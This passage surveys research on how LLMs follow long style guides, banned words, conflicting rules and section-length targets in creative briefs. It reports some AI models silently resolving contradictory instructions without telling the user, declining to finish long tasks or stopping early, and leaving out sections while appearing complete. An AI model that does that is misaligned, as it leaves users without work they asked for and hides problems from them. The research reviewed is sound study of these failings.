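An older study gives a very different picture of how many instructions a model can follow at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and some small models' scores fell early and levelled off at 7% to 15%. As the lists grew, the models increasingly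 left words out instead of using them in the wrong form. The reports usually remained coherent, but o3's became much less so. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so one token in three had to be a required word.

Newer models have surpassed these figures. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the experiment in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all included every word from a list of 500. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. With even longer lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish the report, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and wrote little or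 nothing.

One test found perfect results with 500 rules, while Eliav's found almost none with 80. The choice of measure explains only part of the gap. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50, so it would fail an all-or-nothing test, but a report with all 500 required words would pass under either measure. The tests also used different models, and Eliav's was harder in ways that matter for a creative brief. A business report can grow until every required word fits, whereas Eliav fixed the length and number of paragraphs and banned some words while requiring others. A brief for a 12,000-word story has similar limits, so the 80-rule result is probably a better guide to it than the 5,000-word one.

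Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to remove these differences between tasks and measure a model's limit directly. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to follow rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text, so every replacement was either right or wrong. From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could follow 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. The model's capacity therefore depended on how often it had to apply the rules, even in a task this artificial. The rules in a creative brief also differ in how often they apply, from a ban on "suddenly", which rarely takes effect, to a rule about sentence rhythm, which affects every line.

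### Where the rules go in the prompt

The placement of a list can matter as much as its format. In Eliav's test, moving a list of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for Qwen 35B. The same move lowered adherence by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. A writer can't predict which placement will work better for a new model without trying both.

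The difference between markdown and plain text was usually below two points. The main exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose score with 40 rules was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking the rules. The other four models handled both formats about equally well, so the drop is a fault in Gemini 3.5 Flash and not evidence against writing instructions in prose.

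The order of rules seems to matter mainly in very long lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke later rules more often than earlier ones, and that this bias was strongest with 150 to 200 rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* shuffled lists of up to 12 rules and found that position made almost no difference. A 40-rule style guide is closer in length to 12 rules than to 150, so putting the most important rules first is sensible but unlikely to change much.

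Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt may help more. Kutomanov cites a 2024 test, MMMT-IF, in which users introduced up to six rules over conversations of up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end raised adherence by 22.3 points on average. The gain would probably be smaller for a brief that already lists its rules in one place, because the model doesn't have to search for them. The reminder may also help newer models less. Xu and colleagues found that in conversations of four to ten turns, models followed rules from the first message as often as rules from the last.

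Rewriting the whole list seems to help weaker models most. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 turn each list into a checklist, grouping related rules and specifying which took priority in a conflict. With lists of 8 to 20 rules, adherence rose by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash but didn't improve for Sonnet 4.6.

### Remembering characters and places

A brief for a novel often includes a long list of facts about its characters and world. Eliav's second experiment is a good test of whether a model can find one of them. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures with a program. No model could have seen these facts in training, and many entries were easy to confuse because they shared details such as a discoverer's name. The models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the encyclopedia, in the same four formats, and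 answered questions about it.

Up to 64,000 tokens, or about 1,100 entries, every model answered at least 98% of the simple factual questions correctly in every format. Beyond that length, accuracy fell by an amount that depended on the model and format, and no format was best for every model. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 82% to 87% correctly in three of the formats but only 38% in plain text. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash between 93% and 100%.

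A guide to a few hundred characters and places would fall well within the range where recall was nearly perfect. The bridge story's brief is under 5,000 tokens, far below the length that caused problems, so its length is unlikely to be the reason if a model misses the green paint in section 9.

But writing a story is harder than answering questions, because the model has to notice for itself when an earlier fact matters. Each question in the encyclopedia test named the fact to recall, while a model writing the hearing has no such prompt to mention the colour of the paint. Near-perfect recall in this experiment therefore sets an upper limit on how well a model will use the facts in a story.

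Eliav also asked about facts that the encyclopedia didn't contain, and no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. That is less reassuring for fiction, because writing fiction involves inventing details. If a scene needs Wendell's age and the brief doesn't give it, the model has to make one up, and it may also do so if it overlooks the age in a long brief.

When a question contained a false statement, such as the wrong diameter for a star, the models rarely agreed with it, but they refused to answer more often as the text grew longer. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on these questions rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. In a story, the nearest equivalent to a refusal may be a vague sentence where the brief gave a precise detail, which would be harder to spot than a refusal in a list of answers.

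Long instructions can also be difficult for reasons other than recall. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from real AI applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, and found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. According to Kutomanov's review of the test, the best model gave perfect responses less than 30% of the time. Those models are now old, and the instructions included complicated conditions and descriptions of software tools, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of length alone.

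### From word lists to style rules

Most of these experiments test word rules rather than rules of style. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided a list of given keywords 99.6% of the time, but avoided unsupported superlatives, such as calling something the best without evidence, only 74.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, avoided the keywords 82.2% of the time and the superlatives 72.9%. Claude's lead was 17.4 percentage points on keywords but only 1.7 on superlatives, so a writer may learn very little about how well models follow style rules from progress on keyword tests.

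Xu and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. The models they tested met 90.6% of requirements about tone, persona and scope, but only 37.5% of format rules. Many of those format rules were awkward, such as requiring a keyword at an exact position in the text, while a model asked to take the persona of a tour guide would probably answer in a similar way anyway. Whether a program can check a rule is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. Rules that require precise counting or go against a model's habits are likely to be hard either way.

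LLM judges may also make soft rules look easier to follow than they are. Kutomanov cites a comparison from *When Instructions Multiply* in which models answered prompts with ten rules. An LLM judge marked 65.7% of the answers as perfect, while a program that checked the same rules passed only 21.3%. A program can't check a soft rule such as rule 31. Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges, but averaging doesn't remove any leniency that all three share.

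Goldstein and colleagues ran the test closest to an outline with many rules, and they used newer models. In short documents, as the number of rules per section rose from the lowest level to the highest, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 to 0.93, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.95 to 0.92 and Claude Fable 5's from 0.92 to 0.81. Adding rules to other sections had little effect on strong models. Each step up in the number of rules lowered GPT-5.5's score on a given section by about 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 0.7%, compared with 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. An extra rule for section 7 should therefore do little harm to the best models' work on section 3. But many of these rules specified what a section should cover, so they were more like outline entries than style rules.

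*CS4* (2024) applies the same kind of test to fiction, asking models for stories that meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 requirements. The largest set is almost the size of the bridge story's guide. But these requirements also differ from rules of style, because *CS4* derives them from the content of existing stories.

A rough estimate for the bridge story therefore has to combine results from different tests. Suppose 30 of the 40 rules resemble keyword rules, with a 99% chance of success each, and the other ten resemble the rule about superlatives, with a 75% chance each. Counting each rule once for the whole story, the probability that the story breaks no rules is $0.99^{30}\times0.75^{10}$, or about 4%, compared with 67% if all 40 rules resembled keyword rules. The average story would break about three rules, mostly from the ten style rules, which a writer can check only by reading.

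## How the wording of a style guide affects the text

A client who dislikes melodrama could phrase rule 6 of the sample brief in several ways. The rule currently bans the word "suddenly". It could instead ask the model to write surprises without announcing them, or to reread each sentence and cut any word that warns of a surprise. These versions have the same purpose but can produce different prose. Most of the research concerns bans, probably because a script can check them.

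### Naming a forbidden word

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked for a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word, and collected 16 answers to each version.

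The model's probability of giving the word when nothing forbids it, which Rana calls semantic pressure, shows how much a ban has to overcome. When the pressure was below 0.2, the model broke the ban in 5% of answers. At 0.8 or above, it did so in 44%. With $P_0$ as the pressure, the fitted curve is:

$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

Even at a pressure of 1, where the model would otherwise be certain to use the word, the curve gives a violation rate of only about 45%.

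Rana then took the model's most likely answer to each prompt, which broke the ban in 624 cases. In most of these failures, the ban had suppressed the word too weakly or hardly at all. It had lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 in 39.9% of them and made little difference in 32.9%. In the other 27.2%, the ban had raised the probability, so naming the word seems to have primed the model to produce it.

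The weakness is visible inside the model. On high-pressure prompts, the ban cut the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 when it worked and 0.19 when it failed. The two cases diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of its computation. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. In the final layer, the feed-forward part raised the word's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, by 9.7 when the ban worked and 12.4 when it failed, while attention lowered the score by 1.2 and 0.8. When Rana copied the state of a late layer from a run without the ban into a run where the ban had worked, the word's probability rose by up to 0.38, which is good evidence that these layers carry the ban's effect.

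Rule 6 bans "suddenly", an unlikely word because almost no spot in a story requires it. On Rana's low-pressure prompts, banning a word lowered its probability by 0.02 in the 942 cases where the ban held and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where it failed, which averages out to almost no change. The probability had little room to fall, but these figures still make a ban on a rare word look pointless and slightly risky. A ban is easier to follow in fiction than in Rana's task, though, because a story can easily do without any particular word, while a question with one right answer leaves the model few alternatives.

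*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, by measuring the probability of X after the instruction "do not mention X" and up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, X became more likely after the ban. This rebound was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic, as it usually is in a story, and weakest when the intervening text only repeated its surroundings.

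The experiment is weaker evidence against bans than it looks. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, are base models that were not trained to follow instructions. The comparison prompts also left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. Mentioning a word for any reason can make a model more likely to repeat it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, showed little rebound or even the reverse.

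The party game Taboo is a more practical test, because a player has to describe a word without using the five related words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 194 Italian cards and limited each description to 30 words. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, 25% to 34% of the descriptions followed the rules. Listing them raised this share to 91% for Gemma 3 4B and, for GPT-OSS-20B, to 97% with reasoning and 72% without it.

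Listing the forbidden words in the prompt may have made Gemma's descriptions worse. In another version, a program blocked those words while Gemma was writing. When Gemma then guessed the answers from the descriptions, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 17.0% of the descriptions from this version and 11.3% of those that relied on the prompt alone. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given a list of bans writes too cautiously and says too little. The difference between the two versions is only about 11 cards, so it could easily be noise.

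Naming a single banned word is usually worth the risk of priming the model to use it. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model, almost never used listed keywords in the test described earlier, so priming is probably a minor danger to rule 6 in a current model. The bigger problem is that the rule doesn't cover "all at once".

### Banning a habit

Many style rules target a habit that can take dozens of forms. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes one such habit in a system that drafts a company's bids for public contracts. The system's answers tended to open by restating the client's requirement, which wastes the first sentence.

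The first remedy was to have the model test its own first sentence by deleting everything that came from the requirement. If nothing specific was left, the model had to rewrite the sentence. Two common forms of the fault appeared in 35 and 37 of 144 openings without the test, and in 2 and 0 of 44 with it. On one contract, an LLM judge accepted 27 of 40 answers as properly answering the question, up from 5.

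The final prompt also named two forms that were still causing trouble, with a description and an example of each. Of the 26 faults that survived, 25 took one of those forms. Yu and colleagues conclude that naming a construction concentrates it, but their figures don't establish that. They named these forms because they had persisted, so the same forms might have dominated anyway, and the study has no matching run without the names for comparison.

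Two other incidents in the same project fit that conclusion better. As the researchers tried successive versions of a rule against a certain adjective, the model's uses of the word rose from 11 to 18 and then to 29. In the other incident, a note instructing the model to remove a term from the whole bid named the term five times. The model then began assuring the client in its drafts that the product did not require something the client had never asked about. Similarly, a rule against calling Pruitt sad could produce a narrator who keeps mentioning that Pruitt isn't sad.

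Suppressing one form of a habit can also lead the model to repeat the habit in another form. In one run, the two suppressed forms appeared less often than in any other run, but the judge accepted only 14 of 40 answers because the openings now restated the requirement in other ways, which a word search for the two forms would have missed.

A study of programming gives some support for asking for the desired behaviour directly. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) found that models followed more than 99% of rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but about nine percentage points fewer of those that went against it. Changing the format of the rules didn't close the gap. Positive rules seemed easier to follow than negative ones, which Tang attributes to the difficulty of suppressing a default. Replacing "do not use Y" with explicit steps for using Z might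 therefore help, but Tang didn't test this.

The bid-writing results come from one open-weights model that did no hidden reasoning, and the judge came from the same model family. Most of the comparisons changed more than one thing, and none involved fiction. The self-applied test is still the most promising idea here for style rules, because it checks what a sentence does rather than which words it uses.

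### Prose or tags

In one comparison, Yu and colleagues changed only the format of the notes on how to pitch a particular bid, converting them from prose into nested XML, a markup language that puts each piece of information inside a labelled tag. The judge accepted 23 of 31 answers with the prose notes and 15 of 31 with the XML. The average share of an answer that only restated the requirement rose from 17.6% with the prose to 25.0% with the XML.

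Openings with the client as the grammatical subject more than doubled. Yu and colleagues think this happened because the XML put the client in its own tag at the top of the notes. If so, a character sheet that begins with a tag for Pruitt might lead to more sentences that begin with her name. Yu and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems fair for 31 answers per version on a single contract. Eliav's test, in which format usually made little difference, didn't assess writing quality.

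Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends XML tags, mainly for separating instructions from examples and source material. This is compatible with the bid-writing result. A writer could put tags around the three sample texts so that the model doesn't treat the funeral in them as part of the plot. The style rules could stay as ordinary sentences.

### Features or labels

A style guide can describe a voice with a label, such as "anxious", or list the features that make it sound that way. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova et al., 2026) compared the two approaches using language models that played customers talking to support bots. The models played eight characters, including an Anxious Inquirer and a Busy Multitasker, and each character had two versions. One consisted of adjectives, a short description and example phrases. The other set a level, from none to high, for features such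 as hedging, questions and filler words, and listed what the model must and must not do.

The researchers then counted the features in the conversations. The table shows how well the amounts matched each character's intended levels. A score of 1 means the characters came out in exactly the intended order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Labels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
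| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.09 | −0.07 |

All the Claude and GPT models improved, while Google's Gemini and Gemma models barely changed. Konnelly and colleagues attribute this to differences between model families. But a score near zero means that characters meant to hedge a lot hedged no more than those meant not to hedge at all. That is strange for capable models, and a fault in the set-up seems at least possible. Anyone using Gemini for fiction may want to test both approaches first.

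The score also favours the feature version because it counts features that the labels mostly leave the model to infer. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing short sequences of characters. It estimates how often two conversations by the same customer are more alike than two by different customers, so 0.5 is chance. Feature lists raised it from 0.45 to 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.57 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 5. These gains are smaller than those in the table.

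In a follow-up with GPT-5 mini, the researchers removed the list of requirements and prohibitions and kept the feature levels. The levels alone produced about 70% of the gain in the first score but only about a third of the gain in the second. Much of the difference between the characters' voices therefore came from the list, which included rules against the model's usual helpful-assistant manner. This is a good reason to keep some prohibitions in a style guide.

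The customers still sounded unnatural when the amounts were right. Polite characters repeated "Thank you so much!", and hesitant ones put "um" at the start of sentences. A rule requiring long sentences followed by very short ones could make the bridge story just as mechanical. Characters defined mainly by what they leave out, like the Busy Multitasker, were also still hard to tell apart from the others. The narrator in the sample texts never points out a joke, and such restraint may be easier to show by example than to put in a list.

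### Rules that conflict

Rule 22 allows one simile per section, but the funeral sample has five. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested contradictory instructions by taking 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and other texts, each with several requirements, and adding requirements that clashed with the existing ones. For example, a request that already specified exactly five sentences might also ask for at least ten.

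When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best models were usually right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 out of 100 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 on a scale that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when asked to write the text, most models did so without mentioning the conflict, so a client may never learn that the brief contradicted itself. With one or two conflicts in the request, GPT-4o did this 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the problem in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution itself in the other 9%.

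In the three kinds of conflict where He and colleagues varied the order of the requirements, models were more likely to follow the later one. The bridge story's samples come after its rules, which might make a model more likely to imitate their five similes. But the experiment used pairs of explicit requirements, and a sample text contains none, so the model has to recognise the similes as a feature worth imitating before it can detect the conflict. Models were also worse at detecting conflicts between different types of requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7 when both requirements were of the same type, such as two limits on length, and 74.6 when they weren't. A conflict between a rule and a sample is probably even harder to detect.

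When told to look for conflicts before writing, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked on 40% of requests with no conflict.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and warns that conflicting guidance in its instruction files can make it stop work early. OpenAI advises stating which instructions take priority. For the bridge story, one extra sentence would be enough: "Where a sample breaks a rule, follow the rule."

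### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Both companies publish advice on wording but no test results to support it. They know their own models well, so the advice is worth trying, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Anthropic recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. Its example replaces a ban on markdown with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". It also recommends giving reasons. For instance, a ban on ellipses works less well than an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Finally, it suggests writing the prompt in the style of the desired output, since a prompt full of markdown may produce more markdown.

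Anthropic doesn't follow the first piece of advice strictly. Its sample prompt for reducing bullet points describes the desired prose, then adds rules that begin with "DO NOT" and "NEVER". This resembles the version of the customer experiment that worked best. Anthropic also warns that the same prompt can remove useful structure from the writing of Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less than earlier models. A rule written to correct an old model's habit can therefore overcorrect a new one. For a similar reason, Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions from its programming tool, Claude Code, for its more advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

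OpenAI's GPT-6 guide takes the opposite approach to stock phrases. It offers a prompt that lists words to avoid, including "delve", "foster" and "leverage", along with constructions such as "This isn't about X. It's about Y." OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no such list, and its prompts about style mostly describe what to do. OpenAI may have changed its mind about bans, or the newer model may need fewer of them. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct by default.

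### Two rules rewritten

The ban on "suddenly" could become:

> Rule 6. When something happens without warning, start the sentence with the event, as in "The flashlight went out." The reader should be as unprepared as Pruitt.

This version describes the sentence the client wants, gives a reason and doesn't name the unwanted word. It also rules out "All at once the flashlight went out", which passed the original rule. If the client can't stand the word "suddenly", a script can search the finished story for it. Keeping the original ban as a second sentence would also be reasonable, because strong models are good at avoiding listed words.

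Rule 31, on Pruitt's point of view, suits a self-applied test:

> Rule 31. Check each detail in the narration by asking how Pruitt knows it. If she didn't see it, hear it or remember it, rewrite it. Imagining it doesn't count. When Wendell is on the phone, she has only his voice and the sounds behind it.

The new wording rules out describing Wendell with his feet on the desk, even if she could be picturing it. It also rules out the orange, unless she can hear him peeling it.

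Nobody has tested either rewrite. The second would require much more checking than the test in the bid-writing study. That test covered only the first sentence of each answer, while the bridge story contains hundreds of details. The model would also have to do this checking in its hidden reasoning or in a second draft.

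## Writing every section at the requested length

If a brief bans dialogue in section 7, a script that checks that section for dialogue will pass a story that has no section 7. Most style checks have the same weakness because they find faults only in text that exists.

A model can leave out part of an outline by skipping section 7, merging it with section 8 under one heading, reducing it to a paragraph of summary, or stopping before it gets there. All of these tend to make the story too short, but the total word count doesn't show which one happened, and a story can reach exactly 12,000 words with sections missing.

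### Total length and section length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested how well 26 models write to a given length. They combined 360 tasks, about a third of them creative, with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of instruction (exactly, at most and at least), which made 10,800 requests. If a request asks for $L_{\text{req}}$ words and the model writes $L_{\text{out}}$, the length deviation (LD) is:

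$$\text{LD}=\frac{L_{\text{out}}-L_{\text{req}}}{L_{\text{req}}}$$

Averaging deviations would let a text that is too long cancel out one that is too short. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation into a length score (LS) between 0 and 100. For requests that specify an exact length, the formula is:

$$\text{LS}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5\,\text{LD}} & \text{if LD}<0\\[2pt] 100\,e^{-2\,\text{LD}} & \text{if LD}\ge 0\end{cases}$$

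A text that is 10% too short scores 61, and one that is 10% too long scores 82. The penalty for shortfall is steeper because a user can delete extra words but would have to write the missing ones.

Suppose a model skips sections 7 and 8 of the bridge story, writes four other sections at 600 words and writes the remaining six at the full 1,000. The story has 8,400 words, so its deviation is −30% and its score is 22. The same formula can also score each section separately:

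| Part of the story | Words | Deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six full sections | 1,000 each | 0% | 100 |
| Four short sections | 600 each | −40% | 13.5 |
| Two missing sections | 0 | −100% | 0.7 |
| Whole story | 8,400 | −30% | 22.3 |

The section scores average 55, which is kinder than the score for the whole story because half the sections are perfect.

Now suppose the six full sections are 1,600 words each and nothing else changes. The total is exactly 12,000 words, and the story scores 100. Yet no section has the right length, two are missing, and the average section score is 20. A client who checked only the total would accept this version and reject the first, although the first is much easier to fix.

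For a brief with an outline, counting the words under each heading is more useful. A short script can do this if the brief asks for numbered headings. The script will also flag most merged sections, which look like a missing heading next to an unusually long section.

### Where length accuracy falls

Most models in the LIFEBench test did badly when asked for an exact length. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0, and the other 23 models scored below 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37 as the requested length rose from 256 to 2,048 words. No model consistently scored above 40 at lengths of 4,096 words or more.

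These scores make the models look worse than they were, because a text that is only 18% short scores 40. The bridge story would still have about 9,800 words if it fell short by that much. Creative tasks were also the easiest type for 14 of the 26 models. But the longest request in the main test was for 8,192 words, and the models are now old.

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured content as well as length. It tested 23 models on seven kinds of task, such as turning a list of facts into a biography or a table of transactions into a sales report, with target lengths of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, scored 63.9 out of 100 at the shortest length and 42.3 at the longest. GPT-4o fell from 56.2 to 25.0, partly because it tended to write too little.

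Length alone probably didn't cause the whole decline, because the longer tasks also contained more facts to include or more errors to fix. Creative briefs are similar, since a longer story usually comes with a longer outline. But none of the seven tasks involved writing fiction, and some, such as repairing code, have little in common with it.

### Skipped sections

*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) counts sections, which neither of those tests does. Ten models, mostly from 2024, had to write texts of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a design for each floor of a 100-storey tower. The shorter texts are about as long as the bridge story but have many more sections.

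At 16,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini wrote 97% of the sections, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 94%. The larger GPT-4o wrote only 67%, because it often wrote a few sections as examples and left out the rest. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fell to 78%. The researchers added a prompt to discourage refusals, so an ordinary user might have received fewer sections.

In this test, a section counted as complete if it was present, even if it didn't follow its instructions. About 45% of the long outputs were heavily repetitive, so a long text didn't necessarily contain much.

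*On Stable Long-Form Generation*, published in May 2026, also measures how much the length varies when a model answers the same request five times. Its requests range from 5 to 500 sections and include stories, diaries, dialogues and code. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. They failed about half of the requests for up to 50 sections and every request for more than 50.

The table shows the results for 100 sections. The paper's accuracy figures imply a target of 20,000 words, or 200 per section. Variation is the standard deviation of the five lengths as a percentage of their mean.

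| Model | Average words | Average sections | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.0 | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 20.7 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 4.3 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7.0 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10.3 | 17.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2.0 | 1.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 skipped some sections and wrote the others too short, producing about 21 sections of roughly 90 words each. DeepSeek-R1 wrote only four sections, but they averaged about 280 words, more than the brief required.

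Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent model because it stopped after two sections every time, so its low variation isn't a sign of reliability, and trying again would have wasted money. Another attempt with LongWriter-8B, a model trained specifically for long texts, could easily have produced thousands of words more or fewer.

The gap between GPT-4o mini's 97% in one test and its seven sections out of 100 in the other is hard to explain. The prompt against refusals may explain some of it. Any single figure for skipped sections probably reflects the prompt used as much as the model.

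### From chapter 10 to chapter 40

In one failure from the 2026 study, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for a diary covering 40 days but wrote a fantasy novel about a woman named Lila. It wrote chapters 1 to 10 in order, then skipped the next 29 and went straight to chapter 40, in which Lila looks back as her final years approach. It ended with the closing marker that the prompt had asked for.

The researchers looked for a cause in the model's attention. For each new token $t$, they averaged the attention weights on the words of the prompt that state the requirements:

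$$\bar{\alpha}_t=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|C|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in C}A^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens that state the requirements, and $A^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ in attention head $h$ of layer $l$. Attention heads are parallel units, and each layer has several. $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and heads.

In a normal stretch of writing, this average peaked at the start of each section. It spiked unusually high at around token 750, just before the model left the sequence. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, failed differently. Its peaks vanished after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive.

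The paper interprets the spike as a sign that the model took a shortcut to the end of the task, but calls this evidence correlational. A simpler explanation is that the model has to get the number 40 from the prompt to write "Chapter 40", so attention to the prompt should rise at that moment whatever caused the jump. The spike may therefore be part of the jump and not its cause.

### Forcing the model to continue

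The study's remedy, GLoBo, changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. It prevents the model from choosing the token that ends the text until the last section has begun. It also blocks stock closing phrases such as "I hope these". When a section reaches its target length, GLoBo waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then strongly raises the score of the next heading. If no break comes within a set margin, such as 100 tokens, it forces the heading anyway.

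With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words and 88 of the 100 sections. Its variation was 14%, and an LLM judge scored its stories at 86.7%, the same as without GLoBo. The paper's abstract reports a 148% increase in length and a 69% reduction in variation over "the base model", but those figures match a comparison with LongWriter-8B. The text was about 35 times as long as what Qwen2.5-7B wrote without GLoBo.

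The evidence that GLoBo works on other models is less convincing. Without GLoBo, Llama 3.1 8B's length accuracy on the 100-section task is 48.3% in one table but 1.7% in the main table. The two figures can't both be right unless the set-ups differed in a way the paper doesn't explain.

In the main result, a small model that normally stopped after about ten sections could write 88 when GLoBo prevented it from stopping. The model was evidently able to continue, so its normal output was short mostly because it produced the end-of-text token early.

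Chat users can't alter a model's token scores, but they can ask for the missing sections in a new request. GLoBo also guarantees only that a section has a heading and some text, so it could force a section 9 into the bridge story that leaves out the hearing.

### Why models stop early

Researchers have tested some of the possible causes by changing them, and have only observed others.

The best-tested cause of models writing less than requested is a shortage of long examples in training. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) cites an estimate that answers of more than 2,000 words make up about 0.1% of the data used to fine-tune chat models. In controlled experiments, *LongWriter* (2024) found that the length of the longest fine-tuning examples limited how much a model would write. Adding 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words raised the output of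 existing models to more than 10,000 words.

However, training on longer examples doesn't necessarily lead to complete texts. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the LongWriter version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote longer texts than the original but only 46% of the sections, compared with the original's 94%. Zhang and colleagues found that LongWriter training improved length scores on 8,192-word requests by 22 and 32 points for two models, but the LongWriter version of Llama had a lower average across all lengths than the original.

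Output limits explain much less of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues asked models for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as the model's limit allowed if that was lower. Even in the longest tenth of their outputs, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target. Most of the others stopped far below their official maximum. A larger context window didn't help. When Xiao and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models with versions that had a million-token window, the overall scores were about the same, and the large-window versions did worse at 8,000 tokens.

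*On Stable Long-Form Generation* suggests that some models stop because the context window overflows and the instructions drop out of it. That seems unlikely for GPT-4o mini, which has a window of 128,000 tokens and stopped after about 1,000 words.

Reasoning can use up the space meant for the answer. Xiao and colleagues classified the failures in 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on. In 17% of the failures, the model never finished reasoning. It often copied long stretches of the input into its reasoning, leaving too little room for the final text. The most common failure, at 30%, was doing the easy parts of a request and ignoring the harder ones.

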